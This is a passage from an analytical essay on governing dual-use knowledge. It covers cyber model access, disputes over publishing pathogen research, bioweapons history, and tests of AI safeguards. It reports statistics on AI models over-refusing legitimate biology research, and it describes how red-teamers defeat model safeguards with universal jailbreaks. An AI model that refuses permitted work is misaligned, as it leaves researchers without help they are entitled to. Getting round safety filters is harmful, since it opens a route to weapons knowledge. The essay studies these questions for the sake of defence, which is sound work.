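Other countries also cannot rely on access that one government controls. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. Anthropic has since restored both. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that no country can now depend on such models for its defence unless it makes them itself. The encryption rules of the 1990s were meant for adversaries but also weakened friends in a similar way.

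Early access still helps the many people whose software updates itself, because Apple or Microsoft can repair a flaw before attackers find it. For everyone else, the bottleneck is fixing flaws, and Anthropic has said it will steadily move its support from finding them to getting repairs written and installed. It also recommends measures that don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time, such as keeping detailed logs and requiring a second proof of identity at login, which only 40% of businesses in the UK survey had adopted. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run hacking campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems, so a slow-moving organisation could probably gain more from these basics than from access to Mythos.

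## Biology: disputes over publication and the record of weapons programmes

Biology has kept far less of its knowledge secret than nuclear physics has, despite an apparent reason for secrecy. Someone who finds a software flaw can usually warn whoever is able to fix it, but a biologist who discovers how a virus could become more dangerous often has nobody like that to warn. Attempts to hold back biology papers have mostly delayed publication by a few months. Since 2012 the US government has focused instead on which experiments to fund.

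### Why biology stayed open

In *Genetically Engineered Bioweapons*, the former weapons inspector David Kay points out that nuclear weapons research began in wartime, so governments kept it secret from the start. Modern biology grew up in universities and hospitals, where scientists publish their methods so that others can check them.

*Biosecurity Governance for the Real World*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, traces American control of scientific knowledge to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and a 1985 directive from President Reagan. The directive keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and requires the government to classify anything it wants to control. Nuclear weapons research has mostly followed the act, and biology the directive.

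Openness in biology also has medical benefits, since research on how a pathogen causes disease is often the first step towards a vaccine. Biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium to guard. The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls among governments, lists more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*. Much of this is available around the world, and many pathogens occur in nature. Biology therefore has fewer physical bottlenecks than nuclear weapons do, and far more people work with the relevant materials and equipment.

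### The scientists' own proposals, 2004

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Scientists' main response was the National Academies' 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Its committee named seven kinds of experiment that reviewers should discuss before anyone carried them out or published them in full, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a disease to spread. Local biosafety committees, which already checked genetic engineering at about 400 institutions, would review the plans first. The Academies' committee wanted early review because scientists often share their results with colleagues and at conferences long before they submit a paper.

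The committee left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It opposed a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It argued that vague rules would drive people away from defensive research, and that this was a bigger risk than accidentally publishing something dangerous. It also warned that limits in the United States alone would slow American research and protect hardly anyone.

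The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, as the report had asked, but was slow to act on the board's advice. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the board proposed a system of review in 2007 and was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. By then two papers on influenza had made the question urgent.

### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

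In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used to model human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had obtained a similar result. Both had American government funding and had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

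US officials asked the advisory board what to do, and in December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls this request unprecedented in science, but that overlooks the physicists' committee of 1940. Many flu researchers thought the board was wrong.

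*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the board's plan, under which authorised researchers would still get the details. This was managed access for a scientific paper, but nobody had a system for deciding which of the world's flu researchers qualified or for stopping them from passing the details on.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers. It backed full publication of one unanimously and of the other by 12 votes to 6, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he submitted his revised paper. Both papers were published in full by June.

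The attempt at restriction therefore delayed the papers by several months but kept nothing secret permanently. It could not have concealed the most important fact, because Fouchier had already announced in Malta that H5N1 could be made to spread through the air between ferrets. But it pushed the government to adopt its first general policy on dual-use biology, in the same month as the board's reversal.

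### Horsepox, 2018

The next dispute concerned horsepox, a relative of smallpox that has apparently died out in nature. David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada recreated it with money from Tonix, an American company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Biosecurity specialists objected that the work could make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox, which the world had eradicated by 1980. Evans replied that people had to accept that this was now possible and plan for it, much as supporters of full disclosure argue about software. A smallpox vaccine exists, but most people alive today have never had it.

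Two leading journals rejected the paper. A third, *PLOS ONE*, published it in January 2018 after its committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the work more than a year earlier, and the press had reported it in 2017, so the critics had little left to restrict. The National Academies had listed the synthesis of smallpox as an experiment of concern in 2004, but they proposed reviews in the United States, and the horsepox team was in Canada. The most practical response was probably to get companies to screen DNA orders, which doesn't depend on keeping a paper secret.

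### From papers to funding

The American policy of March 2012 required extra review for federally funded work on 15 pathogens and toxins if the experiment seemed likely to have any of seven dangerous effects. In 2014, leading government laboratories reported a string of accidents, including a shipment of live anthrax that staff had believed was dead. That October, the government stopped funding research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. People call such work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

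The Department of Health and Human Services resumed funding in December 2017 under a new system of review. One of its principles was that nobody should create a pathogen unless it was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers an earlier version of it the most important rule. Studying a virus that would never arise on its own offers little protection, and the laboratory becomes the only likely source of an outbreak.

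The system was rarely used. Epstein reports that the department reviewed four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another and rejected the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition, or the policy missed most of the work it was meant to cover. Researchers had to predict what their own experiments would produce, and they could get this wrong through honest error or because the wrong answer suited them.

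In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy. The order's deadlines had passed by September without a new policy (Reason, 2025), and the rules arrived only in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. It covers every pathogen instead of a fixed list. A single independent board will review borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

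The policy places much lighter restrictions on information. It suggests only that journals "consider" stricter review of risky papers, and it doesn't restrict purely computational research unless a foreign organisation on a government list is involved. A group of officials will monitor how AI and biology are combining, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

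These rules would probably have blocked funding for both bird flu experiments, which American agencies paid for. They would not have stopped the horsepox work, which was Canadian and privately funded. The American government is considering how to cover privately funded research, but that would take new regulations or legislation.

Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long campaigned for stricter rules, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). An American Society for Microbiology official told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps prevent illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

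There is already some sign of over-restriction. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that about half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is odd that it makes up so much of a list of pandemic risks. A rule about broad outcomes can easily restrict the wrong people, as can a filter that reacts to the word "virus".

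### What weapons programmes found difficult

The history of weapons programmes suggests that a paper often gives its reader much less of what a weapon requires than people assume when they dispute its publication. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and concluded that having the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. A programme also had to get its people to use and share what they knew.

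Her later book of the same name compares the American and Soviet programmes. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, she found that the American programme, which ended in 1969, encouraged creative problem-solving by letting knowledge circulate, while the Soviet programme after 1972 compartmentalised knowledge and got little creativity. A roundtable on the book from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, also lists rigid central planning, shortages and political interference among the Soviet programme's problems.

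Secrecy therefore did some harm to the weapons programme itself. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, so it had to hide the work even from many of its own scientists. The treaty had no inspectors and failed to prevent the programme, but it may have made the programme less effective. This offers only limited reassurance, because the Soviet Union had money and thousands of staff and still produced biological weapons.

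Kathleen Vogel studied a former Soviet bioweapons production plant in Kazakhstan. Her *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* found that a militarily useful weapon could not be reduced to "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". It also took tacit knowledge, which the plant's staff had built up over years of work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American programmes helped its weapons scientists find civilian work, which makes sense if this knowledge is the scarce ingredient. In *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), Vogel called for ways to measure how such knowledge erodes over time, since a scientist who has not practised for twenty years may be a smaller risk than one who left last month.

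Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-known case outside government. It had plenty of money and members with scientific training, and it tried for several years to make biological weapons. None of its attacks with them is known to have killed anyone. It then turned to nerve gas, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), found that the leaders gave important jobs to loyal followers who lacked the skills for them, and that secrecy and hierarchy made mistakes harder to fix. They also thought the cult had found chemical weapons easier than biological ones because chemical weapons required less tacit knowledge.

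The cult's failure supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, but Aum was only one group, and its management was unusually bad. A small team of competent people who trusted one another would have had fewer of these problems. Aum also killed people after it switched weapons, so its failure in biology protected people less than it might seem.

### Whether AI weakens this barrier

All these programmes ended before people could turn to AI chatbots for help. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that language models can already help people troubleshoot laboratory work and can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire. It accepts that the need for laboratories, equipment, trained staff and testing is still a barrier, but says this barrier is weakening. Automation could weaken it further by having machines do some of the skilled handwork.

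In a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% said that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two or three years (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). They worried most that AI would help less skilled groups and states. These are expectations, and only laboratory trials can show how much a novice gains.

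AI might also ease the organisational problem. The Soviet Union struggled to get specialists in separate compartments to talk to each other, and a small group with an AI adviser covering every specialism would need fewer specialists. The group would still have to buy materials, do physical work and notice when something had gone wrong. An AI adviser can explain a failed experiment only if the user has observed and described it accurately, and a beginner may do neither. Aum's leaders ignored their staff's limits, and a chatbot might not have changed their minds.

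### Proposals to restrict new data

If AI can supply skills that papers leave out, one response is to limit what AI systems for biology can learn. Some of these systems are trained on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of such systems, after a conference marking 50 years since biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the resulting proposal to how hospitals treat sensitive health records.

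In a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to how much each type might help an AI system learn dangerous properties of viruses. The vast majority of biological data would fall into the lowest level, which has no restrictions. The rules would apply only to new data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

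For data at the most sensitive levels, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer and receive only results that someone had checked, without downloading the data. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the tools, with stricter checks on users as the risk rises.

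The plan acts earlier than a chatbot filter because it applies before any developer has the data. There is some evidence that this would matter, since two large biology models whose developers left out certain viral data did worse on tasks involving those viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they assume measurements of what viruses do are especially valuable to AI, while several existing models predict a virus's fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn the dangerous properties from ordinary sequences, the levels would restrict the wrong data and need revision.

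One objection is the burden on researchers. Existing secure systems were built for analysing patient statistics, and training a large AI model inside one may need special computing equipment. Some of the other proposed protections require hardware that few academics can get, and laboratories tend to resist record-keeping that adds paperwork. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to invest in shared facilities, which would help, but a young researcher might still wait months for permission to run a test that takes an afternoon.

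The burden would also fall more heavily on small laboratories in poor countries, which usually can't employ somebody to handle applications as a famous university can, even if they supplied the samples. Unequal access has caused disputes between governments before. In 2007 Indonesia withheld H5N1 samples because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. If scientists who share samples cannot easily use the resulting data, some countries may stop sharing, and the world would learn about new outbreaks later.

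Reproducibility suffers too, because other scientists can't check a finding without seeing the data behind it. A secure system can reduce this problem by keeping a public log of every analysis and letting critics run their own, but the critics must first get approval. The exemption for outbreaks also leaves a gap. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in that pandemic. Lifting restrictions once an outbreak is under way would help with the new virus, but vaccine designers also relied on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses, and some of that work might have been restricted when they needed it.

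The plan is more practical because it covers only new data, but this also limits what it can achieve. Existing public data would remain available, so the restriction would slow future systems without weakening present ones. The National Academies' 2004 warning still applies, since a laboratory in a country without the rules could publish the same measurements for anyone to use.

### What so few cases can show

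Two influenza papers and one on horsepox are a very small sample from which to judge whether restricting publication works. No publicly known attack has used any of them, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. If the influenza papers had created a 5% chance of an attack every year since 2012, the chance of seeing no attack in fourteen years would still be about half. With a 1% chance each year, it would be 87%. The absence of known attacks is therefore consistent with both figures, and a 5% annual risk would be alarming.

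The same lack of evidence makes it hard to show that restraint has worked. If somebody gave up on a weapon because a paper left out a detail or was never published, there may be no record of it. The harm done by restraint is almost as hard to see, since nobody can identify the vaccine that a cancelled experiment would have led to.

Failed programmes are more informative because they left witnesses to what went wrong. These witnesses mostly describe poor management, missing skills and colleagues who were not allowed to speak to each other, and seldom mention a paper they could not obtain. But historians can study only the programmes that somebody exposed. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet effort only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, about seventeen years after the treaty that banned it, and a better-run programme might have stayed hidden for longer.

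## Tests of refusals and filters in commercial AI models

Safeguards on AI models are much easier to test than restrictions on scientific papers. A researcher can put the same question to 50 models and count the refusals, but nobody can rerun the bird flu dispute with a different decision. Several groups ran such tests in 2026 and found very large differences between models. Their results also show that a model can refuse many requests and still not be good at telling dangerous ones from harmless ones. Other testers have tried to defeat the safeguards, which measures their strength better.

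### Which questions models refuse

SecureBio released the broadest of these tests, BioTIER, in July 2026. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 questions that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Every question went through three rounds of expert review, and the specialists sorted them into three tiers:

| Tier | Questions | Content | Who should get an answer |
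|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge that someone could misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The team put each question ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, asking it plainly, without following up or trying to get round a refusal. If the developer's filter blocked the question, that counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the reply contained the specific information requested, and all three agreed about 96% of the time. A real answer with a warning still counted as an answer, while vague, general information counted as a refusal.

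On the 398 questions in the two riskier tiers, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for an open-weight model to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%. The highest rate among open-weight models was 47.1%, for a model from OpenAI. Lower rates are unsurprising for open-weight models, since they usually run without a developer's filters.

Newer models have tended to refuse more of the risky questions. Google's Gemini models refused about 9–12% in the 2.5 series and 45–54% in the next, while OpenAI's refused 11–26% in the GPT-4 generation and 47–73% in the GPT-5 generation. Anthropic's models differed widely even within one generation, with Claude Opus 4 refusing just over 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 refusing 28.1%. Marshall and colleagues attribute such gaps to the company's decision to put its strongest protections on its most capable models.

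These differences matter because an attacker can choose which model to ask. Only 10 of the 398 risky questions were reliably refused by every model. The least cautious model alone answered 379, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues conclude that one company's 96% refusal rate matters far less if an equally capable model refuses only 6%. The capability of the permissive models is therefore crucial, and many of the most permissive were old or small.

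The most cautious models also shared a weakness. A single theme, which the team has not named, accounted for more than 40% of the risky questions that each of the top four models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. If developers all overlook the same topic, being strict on other topics does not make up for it.

Over-refusal was much less common. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the company's other cautious models answered between 86% and 89%. The questions they wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, where filtering is hardest but where people who study vaccines and outbreaks do much of their work.

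### How refusals change after release

On 2 July the team repeated the test on one leading model from each of four developers, using the same questions and the same scoring. Only weeks had passed since the first run, but three of the four models had changed a lot:

| Model | Risky questions refused in May | Refused on 2 July | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |
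| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |

Gemini apparently improved because Google added a filter outside the model or made an existing one stricter. In May all its refusals came from the model's own replies, and by July almost all came from such a filter. The share of harmless questions that Gemini answered barely changed. This is good evidence that a developer can strengthen a safeguard considerably without blocking more legitimate work, at least when the safeguard starts out weak.

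SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers October and early November, when results changed for two models and stayed steady for most others. xAI's Grok 4.7 went from refusing 88.5% of risky questions to refusing about 80%, and it answered slightly more of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of risky ones. Both changes came from filters. Anthropic had written that it was continuing to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

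The figures for Opus 5.5 suggest that blocking the last few percent of risky questions can mean refusing many more harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered about 4% of the risky questions and refused about 24% of the harmless ones. In late October, Opus 5.5 answered about 1% of the risky questions but refused 63% of the harmless ones. A week later, Anthropic had removed almost a third of this over-refusal with barely any loss of protection, so much of the over-refusal had done little to make the model safer.

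Developers usually publish safety results when they release a model, and those results would not have revealed these changes. A company can weaken a safeguard as easily as strengthen it, and its customers and regulators might never learn of the change without repeated outside tests.

### What a refusal score leaves out

A refusal score is a better measure of a developer's policy than of danger. BioTIER records whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or usable. A weak model that confidently gives wrong instructions gets the same score as a strong model that gives good ones. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper limit on how much information a user could get.

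The score also does not measure how well refusals withstand persistent users, who could still get answers from a model that refuses 96% of plain questions. The questions were all single messages, and the team did not test longer conversations, other languages or deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguard.

More than a third of the risky questions are ones that Marshall and colleagues think verified researchers should be able to ask. A model that refuses them all gets a perfect score for the general public, but it is of little use to a virologist who has no separate route to access. Experts decided which category each question belonged in, and some of those decisions are debatable.

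### Legitimate work refused, concealed hazards missed

Most of BioTIER's risky questions make the risk clear in their wording. Real research requests can be harder to judge, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* attempted to test this. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked like ordinary research but concealed a biological hazard that took some analysis to recognise. One routine task, which resembles work on antivenom, was to design small proteins that would stick to a cobra toxin.

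Ten models attempted the tasks as agents that could open files and use software. Some ran in more than one software set-up, which made 16 combinations of model and set-up. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine, legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks that concealed a hazard. Nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. This gap was wider for organisms that need stricter containment, up to the second-highest level. The highest level had too few tasks to show whether the pattern continued.

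Models that refused more of the dangerous tasks also almost always refused more of the safe ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates. If the safeguards had been distinguishing dangerous work from safe work, some combinations should have been strict on the first and lenient on the second.

Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had started on the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. The team also asked the models to judge whether each task should go ahead, instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they were told to do the work. The improvement is small, and so is the sample, because the filters let few requests through to the models. The result is only weak evidence that a model which understands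 biology will filter it better.

A third benchmark, *RefusalBench*, is designed to isolate what triggers a filter. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target. The three versions of a task might ask for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. They gave the resulting 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and added 15 prompts that openly asked for something harmful.

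Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%, but the highest rates did not belong to the best judges. To measure judgement, Weidener and colleagues used a statistic called Youden's J, which is simply

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or if it refuses nothing. The table gives J in percentage points, first treating the dual-use versions of the tasks as the dangerous prompts, then the 15 openly harmful ones.

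| Model | Harmless versions refused | Dual-use versions refused | J | Openly harmful prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 | 100% | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 67 | 100% | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 30 | 100% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23 | 100% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13 | 96.0% | 92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 | 100% | 9 |

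Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, refused the most prompts and barely distinguished dual-use ones from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra strictness brought no benefit on this test. It may have made the safeguard harder to defeat, but Weidener and colleagues did not try to defeat it.

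Gemini's results are poor if a model should refuse dual-use requests, but excellent if it should refuse only openly harmful ones. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of a treatment. I would put more weight on the score for openly harmful prompts, though it rests on just 15 of them.

 

A model's refusal rate can also differ widely between benchmarks, so no single figure describes how cautious it is. Opus 4.7 refused 21% of the harmless questions in BioTIER and 77% of the harmless tasks in RefusalBench. Kimi K2.6 refused less than 30% of BioTIER's risky questions but nearly everything in RefusalBench. Protein design may trigger filters that general biology questions do not, and the two teams may have accessed Kimi through services with different filters.

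Private companies produced both BioSecBench-Refusal and RefusalBench, and companies that use AI for biology have an interest in fewer refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* acknowledges that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe. But they all come from published research, so a model that refuses them applies a stricter standard than scientific journals do.

### How much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard

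The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards more directly. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's. The expert used an already public weakness against the earlier model but had to find a new one for the later model.

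The institute nevertheless defeated every system it tested. Seven hours is also only one working day, although the institute expects a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers just two models and does not measure how much more the later one could help an attacker. It therefore shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but not that they are improving faster than the danger is growing.

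Progress has also been uneven. On one model, experts needed about five hours to defeat the safeguards on biology but 10 minutes for those on another kind of harmful request. An open-weight model took them 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. Even among recent closed models from different companies, the time needed to defeat the biology safeguards differed by more than a factor of ten.

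The institute thinks the strength of a model's defences depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into building, testing and deploying them. It found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better by themselves, though it had expected they might. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the result may not hold exactly for biology. But BioTIER's results suggest the same. A change to Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters after release raised its refusal rate by 28 points, and the rates of two Claude models of the same generation differed by more than 60 points.

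This weakens the argument that defence advances automatically with attack. A more capable model lets its developer build a better filter, but somebody still has to build it, test it and pay to run it. If nobody does, the model becomes more useful to an attacker while its safeguards do not improve. The AI Security Institute thinks it will be very difficult to defend every model that reaches a dangerous level, and sees strong safeguards on the leading models mainly as a way to gain time, much as Toner does.

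### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic has published more than most developers about what such effort involves. Its constitutional classifiers are filters trained on examples that AI generates from a written set of rules, called a constitution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company builds them:

1. Staff write the constitution in ordinary language. It lists categories of harmful content and categories of harmless content, such as explanations of school chemistry. The harmless categories are essential for limiting over-refusal.
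2. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes questions in every category, together with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating and rewording them and by imitating known attacks. Another model invents new attacks to add to the collection.
4. Anthropic trains one classifier to judge questions and another to judge answers. It includes a large stock of ordinary harmless text, again to reduce false alarms.

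The answer classifier works while the model is writing. After each token, which is a word or part of one, it estimates

p(harmful | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

The system estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the first k tokens, and stops the answer at that point if the estimate passes a set threshold. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the constitution and generate new examples, without waiting to collect them from real attackers.

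Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype classifier system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The task was to get the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in full detail. The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too many harmless questions. A later version refused far fewer, though it still added almost a quarter to the computing the model needed. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug-bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against this generation of classifiers.

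Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the system in three stages. They first replaced the two separate checks with one that reads each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless by itself. The new check was stronger but needed about 50% more computing. They then added a small classifier that reads everything first and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe of the model's internal activity, which reuses calculations the model has already done, and also combined a probe with the larger classifier.

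The table compares the versions. A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The compute figures are relative to the separate checks and are calculated from the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Version | Serious weaknesses found | Attackers' queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
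|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1 |
| One check on both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | about 0.3 |
| Internal probe, then probe and classifier | – | – | lowest of the four | about 0.04 |

The fall in cost is large and easy to believe. The gain in strength is less certain, because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the first two versions were equally strong and every query had the same small chance of success, a result at least as favourable to the second would still occur about a quarter of the time. The time needed to find attacks is more encouraging. Testers found four attacks that got past the separate checks on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each, and only one that did so against the combined check, after 100 hours.

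More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version produced no method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. However, these are the company's own tests, and people paid to look for weaknesses do not always find them. Expert testers outside the bounty programme defeated the version with two classifiers, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The final version's false-alarm rate of 0.05% covers all ordinary traffic, so a Claude model could have that rate and still refuse most harmless protein-design tasks. If one conversation in 5,000 were a harmless request of that kind and the filter blocked them all, the overall rate would rise by only 0.02 percentage points. A developer can report a tiny average while a small group of scientists finds the model almost unusable, so it would help if companies published false-alarm rates for biology separately.

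### Filtering nuclear questions without sharing the secrets

Nuclear filters pose an additional problem because much of what they should catch is secret. Anthropic cannot list dangerous nuclear facts without knowing them, and the government cannot simply hand over a list. Since April 2024 the company has worked on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

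NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that they could legally share it with Anthropic's staff. According to Anthropic, the company turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, and the NNSA checked the results. They repeated the process several times. Because the conversations were artificial, the NNSA did not have to reveal classified information and Anthropic did not have to reveal what its users had written.

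In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its decisions were correct. For those figures to hold, nearly three-quarters of the test conversations must have been dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at just over 300, so only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have had roughly a one-in-eleven chance of raising no false alarms in that test. In real use, where almost every nuclear question is innocent, false alarms at a 3% rate would far outnumber the dangerous conversations.

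By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, where it produced some false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

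The arrangement is a sensible way to use secret knowledge without spreading it, and Anthropic has offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. But the test conversations were developed from examples the NNSA supplied, so they mainly show that the classifier learned to detect the dangers the agency had identified. If the agency's list omits a danger, perhaps because describing it would reveal a secret, the classifier would miss it and the test would not reveal the failure. Outsiders cannot inspect the list for such omissions.

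## Misuse found and access restricted since release

Researchers write the questions they use to test whether models refuse. Only a model's provider can see what its customers actually ask, and providers had published very little of this information for biology. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence.

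### Five cases from one company

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What the biology filter did |
|---|---|---|
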